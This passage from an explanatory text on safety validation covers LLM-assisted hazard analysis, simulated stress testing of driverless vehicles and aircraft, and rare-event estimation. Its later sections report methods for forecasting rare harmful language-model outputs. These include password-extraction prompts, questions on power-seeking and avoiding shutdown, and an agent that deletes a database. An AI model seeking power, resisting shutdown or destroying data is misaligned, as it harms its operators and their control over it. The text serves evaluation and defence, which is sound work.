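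Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a chemical process and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. Text can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. For example, "the valve sticks open" and "the valve sticks closed" differ by one word but can lead to opposite accidents. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures.

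*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes the same gap in other engineering documents. The models' texts closely resembled those of experts, but they contained unfounded estimates and specified requirements too early.

Studies of STPA have given similar results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarize two earlier studies in which at most about half of the models' answers were correct. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not analyze the system as a whole or follow up on their earlier answers. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, a 2025 study of emergency braking and electricity management, also found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention, but potentially able to outperform human experts in a carefully designed process.

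Most of these models are now several generations old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analyses. All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which the motor drives the car when it shouldn't. The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for reproducing the experts' chain of cause and effect.

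In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues count the missing slope and distance as a serious omission because both affect whether a driver can stop in time. But their printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so some of the low scores may reflect details only the experts knew.

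The models did worse at rating how serious each hazard was. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, derives a risk class from severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid harm). The best combination of model and prompt gave the right class 53% of the time. A few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, were more accurate on severity than 12 of the 18 combinations.

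When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly put 41% of the more serious cases in the lowest class, compared with 15% without that step. This mistake is worse than inventing a hazard, because an engineer can delete an invented hazard during review, while a real hazard put in the lowest class may get no further attention.

*RECALL-MM* (2025) uses recalls of consumer products to compare a model's predictions with what went wrong. The model predicted choking and crash hazards well from descriptions of how products look, scoring 0.93 and 0.91. But it rarely predicted poisoning for children's toys, although recall records include such cases. A toxic coating doesn't show in a picture, and a description of a taxi similarly would not show a delayed message between its computers.

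### Whether suggestions narrow the search

A list of suggestions can also affect what people then think of on their own. Even professional mechanics did not allow enough for the branches missing from a fault tree. A language model's list of hazards likewise leaves things out wherever the model has gaps, and it may look just as complete as the tree. Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that checklists carry the same danger.

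Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, calls this narrowing a "competence shadow" and builds a simple model of it. Suppose an AI draft contains a share a of the safety issues, and a reviewer working alone would find a share h. After reading the draft, the reviewer keeps only a fraction s of that ability. Together they find

a + (1 − a) · s · h

Siddique calculates s by multiplying four effects. The AI's draft narrows the kinds of failure the reviewer considers (0.8), checking it leaves 30% of the reviewer's effort for new ideas (0.3), the reviewer drops some findings that the AI did not make (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6). The product is about 0.1. If the draft contains 65% of the issues (a = 0.65) and the reviewer alone would find 85% (h = 0.85), the two together find 68%. By this formula, the draft would need to contain about 84% of the issues for the pair to match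 the reviewer alone (Siddique gives 74%, which seems to be a slip).

If the person works first and then asks the AI to find gaps, the estimate rises to 90%. If three people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, it is 88%. The difference means little, because Siddique adjusts only the second estimate for blind spots that people and AI share.

These inputs are illustrative, as Siddique acknowledges, and some look pessimistic. A reviewer who spends 30% of the usual time on new ideas will probably find more than 30% of the usual number, since the easiest ones come first. The best field evidence Siddique cites is an experiment with 758 consultants, in which those with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers to measure the effect directly.

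Until such studies exist, working first and asking the model afterwards is an easy precaution. The taxi team could finish its stadium premortem, then give a model the plan without the team's list, so that neither list narrows the other.

Review takes most of the time. Liang and Sin's system writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At three minutes a row, an engineer needs ten hours to check them. If the share of valid rows is similar to what Lee and colleagues found, more than 120 will be wrong. Managers who see only how quickly the rows appear may cut the time engineers need to check them and look for what is missing.

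## Searching for failures in simulation

A computer can run a simulated taxi through millions of situations, including ones that no engineer or language model suggested. Choosing the situations at random is slow because, as in test driving, nearly all of them end safely. A search program instead uses the result of each run to choose the next situation.

The program needs a simulator, which calculates what the taxi and everything around it do next. It also needs a set of disturbances, the things it may change, such as a pedestrian's movements or the error in a sensor reading. As the Stanford AI Lab explains, engineers can draw on expert knowledge or recorded data to model how likely each disturbance is. Then they define failure, for example as any collision, and choose a measure of how close a run came to it, such as the smallest gap between the taxi and a pedestrian. Without that measure,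 the program has no basis for choosing which safe runs to build on.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, which searches for any failure, from most-likely failure analysis, which searches for the most probable one. Estimating a failure rate from these failures requires further methods, such as importance sampling.

### Adaptive stress testing

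Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a game against the system. At each time step a learning program, called the agent, chooses the disturbances. The simulator moves everything forward one step and returns a reward. Over thousands of runs the agent learns which disturbances earn the highest total. Its objective is to

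maximize Σ log p(xₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

where xₜ stands for the disturbances at step t and p(xₜ) for their probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest sum belongs to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb as a driverless taxi approaches. At each of three steps, the agent chooses a change in the pedestrian's speed and an error in the taxi's estimate of where the pedestrian is. If both follow a bell curve around zero, a disturbance of z standard deviations adds −z²/2 to the sum, leaving out a constant that is the same for every run. A collision ends the run without a penalty. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the taxi and the pedestrian. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren,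 Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty, but the runs here are invented.

| Run | Disturbances | Summed log probability | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | None | 0 | Misses by 4 metres | −14,000 |
| Brisk walk | Speed up by 1 standard deviation at each step | −1.5 | Misses by 0.5 metres | −10,501.5 |
| Brisk walk, poor reading | The same, plus a position error of 1 standard deviation at each step | −3 | Collision | −3 |
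| Sudden leap | One change in speed of 6 standard deviations | −18 | Collision | −18 |

At first the penalty for missing dominates, and the agent learns that a brisk walk brings it closer to a collision than an ordinary walk does. Once it has found collisions, their rewards differ only because some are more probable than others. The agent settles on the collision with the brisk walk and the poor reading because it is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as the one with the leap.

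As Lee and colleagues point out, a search can nearly always find some failure, because it can make an oncoming car swerve into the taxi's lane too late for any planner to avoid a crash. Engineers can do more about the brisk walk, since they could make the taxi slow down for people approaching the kerb.

However, the ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Under the bell curve, the leap is about 66 million times less probable than walking on steadily, but children run after balls much more often than that.

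Koren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The car followed a simple driver model that did not respond to people until they were in the road. In one set-up, the agent hardly had to intervene because the pedestrian kept walking and the car responded too late. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. The agent returned these collisions because the definition of failure covered every collision. A narrower definition would need a formal rule about who is at fault.

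### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions.

The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the agent could not see, so the agent chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator and returned to an earlier moment by replaying them. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) handle the same problem in ship collision avoidance by giving the agent a memory of its past observations.

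The agent found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% is the search's success rate, not a failure rate for ACAS X, because the aircraft started in positions likely to bring them close together and the agent then steered them towards failure. In encounters where the agent found no failure, it may have missed one.

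Most of the two-aircraft failures required a rare combination of turns, climbs and bad timing. One of the three-aircraft failures revealed a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and occasionally all three received conflicting messages and an instruction to keep to the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without separating in height. The developers already knew about this flaw, but the agent found it without any hint that it existed.

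Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a failure with one system but not another. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 failures that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. After retraining its vision software, a taxi operator could also search for situations in which a taxi crashes with the new release but not with the old one.

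### Any failure, or many

Falsification searches for a simulated run that breaks a requirement, and it doesn't need probabilities. The program scores each run by how far it is from breaking the requirement. If a taxi has to stay a metre away from pedestrians, the score is the smallest gap minus one metre, and a negative score is a failure. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models for this search. In one example, they look for a pattern of throttle and braking that makes a simulated car with an automatic transmission break its requirement.

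Falsification programs generally try to push the score as low as possible. In the pedestrian example, such a program would count either collision as a failure, and would return the leap if it broke the requirement by more. This is reasonable when engineers have no probabilities they trust, or when they expect someone to cause a failure on purpose. Otherwise they may spend weeks on failures that will never happen.

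Both kinds of search tend to return the same failure repeatedly, so an engineer who fixes it learns little about the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this repetition as the drawback of falsification methods, including AST.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) try to generate many different failures, roughly in proportion to their probability, in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They use a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into new examples like those in its training data. Their method first runs the simulator with random disturbances, keeps the runs that came closest to failure (for example, the closest half), and trains the model to produce similar disturbances.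 It then runs the simulator with the model's disturbances, retrains the model on the runs closest to failure, and repeats this until the runs it keeps are failures.

They compared the method with AST on several tasks. In one, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad. In another, an F-16's autopilot had to avoid hitting the ground despite errors in six readings at each of 200 time steps, so there were 1,200 numbers to choose. Coverage is the share of known failures that have a generated failure close by.

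| Task | Method | Share of runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
| Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 |

AST's coverage is low partly because it is designed to find a single failure. A larger problem is that measuring coverage requires a list of known failures. Delecki and colleagues built theirs by random sampling, which took two billion runs for the lander, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. For much rarer failures, building such a list would take too much computation, so nobody knows how many of them the diffusion model would cover.

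*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a car crossing an intersection from any starting position. When the other car came from the south, random sampling produced 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, while 21% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision, with a coverage of 0.80. When the other car came from the west, fewer than 1% of the model's runs ended in a collision, and the coverage was 0.43. A method that finds more varied collisions can also find them less often. With the other car coming from the north, an older sampling method produced collisions almost three times as often as the diffusion model but covered only about half as many of the known ones. Wang and colleagues chose a level of sensor error that would cause enough collisions to study, so these rates don't show how often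 a real car would crash.

### Building scenes nobody has recorded

Altering a pedestrian's speed will never put traffic lights on a truck. Amos-Binks and colleagues propose generating the scenes themselves, in two ways.

The first approach starts from errors in use. When a car on the road mislabels an object, engineers use a generative model to produce similar objects, such as stop signs with different amounts of fading or road surfaces with different shadow patterns. They then test the whole fleet's next release on these objects.

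The second takes objects that the software recognizes well and puts them in unusual positions or combinations, such as a road sign lying on the ground or a truck with a traffic light painted on its side as an advertisement. The generator would need some knowledge of the physical world to keep the scenes possible. A rule such as "load any roadside object onto any vehicle" would produce the truck carrying traffic lights even if nobody had thought of it, but it would also produce many harmless scenes.

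Amos-Binks and colleagues offer this as a challenge to other researchers and report no experiments. A generator would also need a suitable definition of failure. If only collisions count, a taxi that brakes hard behind the truck on an otherwise empty simulated road passes the test. It would fail if the test also counted the entry from the STPA analysis, braking hard when no signal applies.

### A commercial truck

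Most published searches have used simple driver models, which crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of both AST and diffusion-based sampling on a commercial planner, from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position.

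With random errors, a standard driver model crashed in 40% of runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, the planner's failure rate under these errors is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing (AST) made the planner crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion model made it crash in nine of 300. At cloud prices, finding each collision cost about 2 cents with AST and 52 cents with the diffusion model.

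AST's objective favours likely failures, but its collisions were much less plausible than the diffusion model's. Its position errors had an average summed log probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model, whose errors were about as likely as ordinary random ones. The AST agent had learned actions that the collision did not require. It needed to shift the car's apparent position to the left, but it first shifted it to the right, which only made the sequence less probable. An agent with limited training may find failures that are much less likely than the most likely ones.

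Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five were failures of the planner. Warner and colleagues also grouped AST's collisions into three types and rebuilt a typical sequence of errors for each. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario they tried, which makes them more useful to engineers than 300 separate crashes.

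They did not test whether any of the collisions would happen to a real truck.

### What holds carmakers back

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at one carmaker to assess research on testing driving systems that use AI from end to end. They searched 1,389 papers and kept 17, 16 of them about generating dangerous scenarios. Only one dealt with how to argue that testing is complete, although the practitioners had rated that as one of their two most important questions.

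The practitioners found most of the methods promising, and the company already used a few similar ones. Their main concern was realism. They questioned searches that only try to make a car break a rule, such as a speed limit, because the resulting scenes may be implausible. They also doubted that tiny changes to individual pixels resemble anything a camera would record. They were more interested in a study of misleading patterns printed on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had already seen clothing colours cause software to miss people.

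Some obstacles were more mundane. Many of the company's test scenarios are recordings of real drives, which a search program can't freely alter. Several methods chain many separate tools, which would take a lot of engineering to integrate with the company's own. The practitioners also wanted a common way to compare the methods.

Even simple scenarios have many parameters. The intersection task that Delecki and colleagues used has four sensor errors at each of 24 time steps, or 96 numbers, far too many to try in every combination. Engineers make a search manageable by fixing most of what could vary, such as the weather or the parked cars, but the program then can't find failures that depend on changes in those conditions.

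### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated crash may come from a flaw in the simulator, and a scenario that is safe in simulation may be dangerous on the road. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines many simulator runs, which take few resources, with a few tests of the target system. For each new scenario, the program checks whether the simulator's and target's results rise and fall together in similar scenarios. It relies heavily on the simulator's result to predict a failure if they do, and ignores it if the two are unrelated. The program then tests the target where it predicts failures, while spreading the tests over different kinds of scenario.

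With the same number of target tests, it found up to twice as many failures as competing methods, which is a useful gain. The targets in the driving tasks included a more realistic simulation and a set of real camera images, but never a car on the road. The physical test was on a four-legged robot.

Some search programs use a stand-in for the driving software to build a library of dangerous scenarios. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that these libraries often work badly on software that behaves differently from the stand-in. Their program corrects its predictions as test results come in. It also takes a fixed share of its tests from ordinary traffic, regardless of its predictions, so that a mistaken prediction can't permanently rule out a scenario.

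A simulation's probabilities can be wrong even when its physics is right. If it treats sensor errors as independent and equally likely to be to the left or right, the chance of 20 in a row to the left is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But if the camera has been knocked out of line by a kerb, every error can be to the left. Those errors have a common cause, so multiplying their probabilities makes the failure seem far less likely than it is.

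Simulators also leave things out. Lee and colleagues' simulator had no sensor noise, and its pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. It also lacked the early warnings that ACAS X gives about nearby traffic, which made some sudden manoeuvres seem more likely than they are. These omissions were known, but an unnoticed one is worse, because the search finds no failure there and gives no sign that anything is missing.

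A search can also miss a failure by ending a run too early. Koren and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both end a run as soon as a failure occurs. A search built that way for Cruise's taxi would have stopped at the impact, before the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. To find that manoeuvre, engineers would have had to define moving with a person under the car as a second failure, and simulate what the taxi does after a crash.

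## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A search program may find a simulated run in which a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, but that run does not show how often such a collision would happen. The operator needs the frequency to decide whether the fault can wait for the next software release or should block this one. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample traffic situations at random from the operating distribution, simulate them, and count the collisions.

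Suppose a share p of runs end in a failure. After n runs, the estimate (failures divided by n) has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error ε:

ε = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

n ≈ 1/(pε²)

Estimating a failure probability p of 0.00001 with a relative error ε of 10% takes 1/(0.00001 × 0.01), or ten million, runs. At one second per run on one processor, that is almost four months of computing. An error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures no matter how rare the failure is, because the expected number of failures in n runs, np, has to equal 1/ε².

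A strength of plain sampling is that its accuracy doesn't depend on how many things vary in the simulation or on how the failures are scattered among them (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*). Other methods need far fewer runs but are less reliable in this respect.

### Weighting dangerous runs

In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and count each failure for correspondingly less. As in the formula for residual risk, the failure rate is the sum of P(x) · f(x), with f(x) equal to 1 for a failure. Multiplying and dividing by another distribution Q(x) changes nothing, provided that Q gives some probability to every scenario that can fail:

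p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The program can therefore draw its scenarios from Q and average the weighted results w(x) · f(x), where the weight w(x) is P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose a taxi hits pedestrians only when a low sun shines straight into its camera. This glare occurs on one trip in 1,000, and the taxi hits a pedestrian in 1% of simulated runs with the glare, so the true failure rate is 0.00001 per trip. The engineers include the glare in half of their 20,000 simulated runs.

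| Light | Share of real trips | Share of simulated runs | Weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 100 in 10,000 runs |
| Any other | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 in 10,000 runs |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001. It is based on about 100 failures, so its relative error is again about 10%, but it took 1/500 as many runs as plain sampling.

The ideal Q would produce only failures, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this Q requires already knowing p, but the diffusion model of Delecki and colleagues comes closer than guesswork.

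### Failures that the sampling misses

Suppose the taxi has a second fault that the engineers don't know about. In one run out of 25,000, it hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus in ordinary light. The true failure rate is now about 0.00005, five times what it was before.

The 10,000 runs in ordinary light contain 0.4 of these collisions on average, so there is a 67% chance that they contain none. The engineers would then get 0.00001 again, with an apparent error of 10%. If one collision occurs, its weight of 1.998 adds 0.0001 to the estimate, raising it to more than twice the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a single calculation will most likely give a fifth of that rate. Simulating only low sun would have given the low figure every time.

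*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that this kind of underestimate can go unnoticed because the results look normal. To prevent it, the method divides the failures into regions and directs some of the sampling at each. Arief and Bai (2021) find the regions by training neural networks to separate failures from safe runs, in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. When they can't guarantee a precise estimate of the failure rate, they give a trustworthy bound instead.

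### A bound from mixed sampling

Engineers often use a simplified model to calculate which starting conditions are safe, such as the distances and speeds from which a car can always brake in time. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conditions in such a set turn out to be unsafe in a more detailed simulation. DNV, the Norwegian certification company, summarizes the method as "find, target, certify" in its plain-language account, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

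To find the failures, a statistical model predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and the program mostly tests points near that boundary, where the prediction is least certain. It then draws a share α of its runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from the operating distribution. Because of this mixture, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so one unexpected failure can't swamp the estimate. The last step is to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate:

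bound = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

N is the number of runs, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. β is the accepted chance that the true rate is above the bound. The bound holds even if the statistical model misses some failures, because the ordinary runs can still produce them.

In the first case study, one car follows another and has to brake in time. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the set of starting conditions that would be safe if the car braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and then simulated cars that braked at only 3. About 0.85% of the starting conditions in the set led to a collision, nearly all of them close to its edge. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank about tenfold, compared with about threefold for a standard bound based on plain sampling.

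The second case was a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights for five seconds. Its starting state had 12 dimensions, and the statistical model missed some of the failures. A million runs with α = 0.15 gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true rate of about 0.0137. The new bound was closer, but the difference would change few decisions.

Both systems failed about once in 100 runs, which is common by the standards of safety engineering. For rarer failures, the last term of the formula makes the bound much larger than the estimate. In the taxi example, with only the low-sun fault, 20,000 runs and β = 0.05, the three terms are roughly 0.00001, 0.000003 and 0.00086, so the bound is 87 times the estimate. After a million runs the bound would be 0.000028, but a million plain runs, with about ten failures, would give a lower standard bound of 0.000017.

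Most of this penalty would remain even with a better formula. About half of the 20,000 runs come from ordinary traffic, and by the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure can't exclude an unknown fault that occurs 3 times in 10,000. Importance sampling saves runs on the faults that engineers already suspect, but they still need roughly as much ordinary testing as before to put an upper bound on the rate of the others.

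### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation does not require engineers to say in advance where the failures are. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to calculate earthquake risk to tall buildings and bridges. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) compares the idea to flipping a coin. Getting 20 heads in a row is rare, but it consists of 20 events that each have a probability of one half.

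For the taxi, the steps could be ever closer encounters with a pedestrian:

| Step | Smallest gap between taxi and pedestrian | Probability, given the previous step | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 metres | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Under 3 metres | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Under 1.5 metres | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Under 0.6 metres | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | Collision | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The program chooses the distance limits itself. It simulates ordinary traffic, sorts the runs by their smallest gap and sets the first limit so that a tenth of the runs fall below it. Then it makes small random changes to those runs, such as a slightly faster pedestrian. It rejects any change that takes a run back above the limit and accepts the others at rates that keep common conditions common. This produces a full new set of runs that all come within the first limit of 5 metres. The closest tenth of these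 set the next limit, and the program repeats the process until collisions are frequent enough to count.

Each step needs few runs because a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate. With n independent runs, the squared relative error of one step is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n), or 9/n, and over five steps it adds up to 45/n. An overall error of 10% then takes 4,500 runs per step, or 22,500 in total. In practice it takes more, because each run is a small change to another and so the runs are not really independent. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) allow 20,000 runs per step in *SCARCE*, or 100,000 in total, which is still 100 times fewer than plain sampling needs. In *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016), 10,000 samples gave a relative error of about 4%, compared with 48% for plain sampling. Plain sampling would have needed about a million samples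 to do as well.

Subset simulation's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures get rarer. For a failure rate of one in a billion, plain sampling needs 100 billion runs to estimate the rate with an error of 10%. Subset simulation needs nine steps and perhaps a few hundred thousand runs, even allowing for the similarity between runs.

However, the method needs a measure of closeness that leads towards the failure. The smallest gap works well for a pedestrian who walks a little too fast, but it doesn't help with a taxi that brakes for traffic lights carried on a truck as cargo. A run behind an empty truck is no nearer to that failure than a run behind a bus. If one kind of failure has near misses and another has none, the program will follow the near misses and may leave the other kind out of the estimate.

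### Extrapolating from a language model's worst answers

A developer might test a language model on 1,000 requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use small tests to estimate the risk across billions of requests.

The method uses the fact that a model can reply differently to the same request. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly generated reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a harmless reply in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and knowing that probability is far more informative than knowing that the model passed. The developer can measure it by generating many replies or, if the unwanted behaviour is a reply with a specific wording, calculate it from the probabilities the model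 gives to each word.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in n exceeds is the point where S equals 1/n:

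ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose the driverless taxis have a voice assistant based on a language model, and it occasionally tells passengers they can get out while the car is in a lane open to traffic. The engineers measure the elicitation probability for each of 1,000 requests. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through two points instead of ten.

| Share of requests | Elicitation probability they exceed | −ln p |
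|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.006 | 5.18 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.02 | 3.89 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.05 | 2.91 |

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor, here a quarter, each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the engineers generated one reply to each test request, they would almost certainly see no dangerous replies. But they should expect the worst of a million requests to get a dangerous reply about one time in 20.

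Many requests with moderate elicitation probabilities can also create a large total risk. If each of 100,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%, even though no single request is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments and also used the extrapolated probabilities to forecast this total risk.

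The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

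These tests mostly measured the probability of a single sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some request would have an elicitation probability above one half. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, the method predicted the highest probability with an average error of 5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended use.

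The forecasts assume that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the line to be straight, and that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. The second assumption held in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets of requests from the same pool.

### Why an extrapolation can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the error of such a forecast into parts:

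forecast − true maximum = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from the randomness of the highest scores. On average it makes the forecast too high for practically any test size a developer would choose, which is the safer direction. The curvature term appears when the tail bends and can have either sign. The occupancy term always lowers the forecast. It appears when a rare kind of request is much riskier than the rest and none happens to be in the test. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the rare kind's risk can't be estimated from it, however well it fits.

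To show that forecasts can be too low when a test misses a rare kind of request, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small language model a password and told it not to reveal it. About 0.3% of the requests were optimized to extract the password. A test of 44 requests would contain none of these about 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. The forecasts were too low, as intended.

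Requests from real users gave a similar result. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chats and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a word from a blocklist. The worst-case forecasts were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found that forecasts tended to be too high, perhaps because they generated the requests for each topic from a single instruction, which would make those requests more alike than ones from real users. Developers therefore can't assume that errors in the forecasts will overstate the risk.

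Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures follow the line, by training it to reduce the forecast error over many sets of requests. This can make the model less safe, because a model's worst case also becomes easier to predict if the model gets worse. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore applies only the training signals that would lower a risk score. With this restriction, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability became negligible.

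The idea is promising, but it has been tried only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also needs a large set of requests for training, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

### Importance and subset sampling for language models

Extrapolation estimates risk across many requests. An operator may also want to know how often one fixed request leads to disaster, for example when an AI agent that usually tidies a database instead deletes it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate this with importance sampling. They retrain a copy of the model until it produces the unwanted output often. They generate outputs from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

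The weights are hard to control because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens just 5% more likely, the whole text becomes about 130 times more likely (1.05¹⁰⁰). The copy may also learn one way of producing the failure and rarely produce others that are common in the original, which makes the estimate too low, as in the example of the pedestrian behind the bus. Yang and colleagues limit how far the copy can drift from the original and tighten the limit when a few outputs begin to account for most of the total weight.

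They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where the true values were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With only 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, close enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Most of the events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appear, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

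Subset simulation is again difficult to apply because there is no obvious way to measure how close a reply is to a failure. Wang and colleagues record a neural network's internal activity for known failures and known safe cases, then score each new case by how near its activity is to that of the failures. They tested this on a classifier that misread 0.40% of slightly altered images of handwritten digits. Their estimates matched the true rate to two significant figures, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%.

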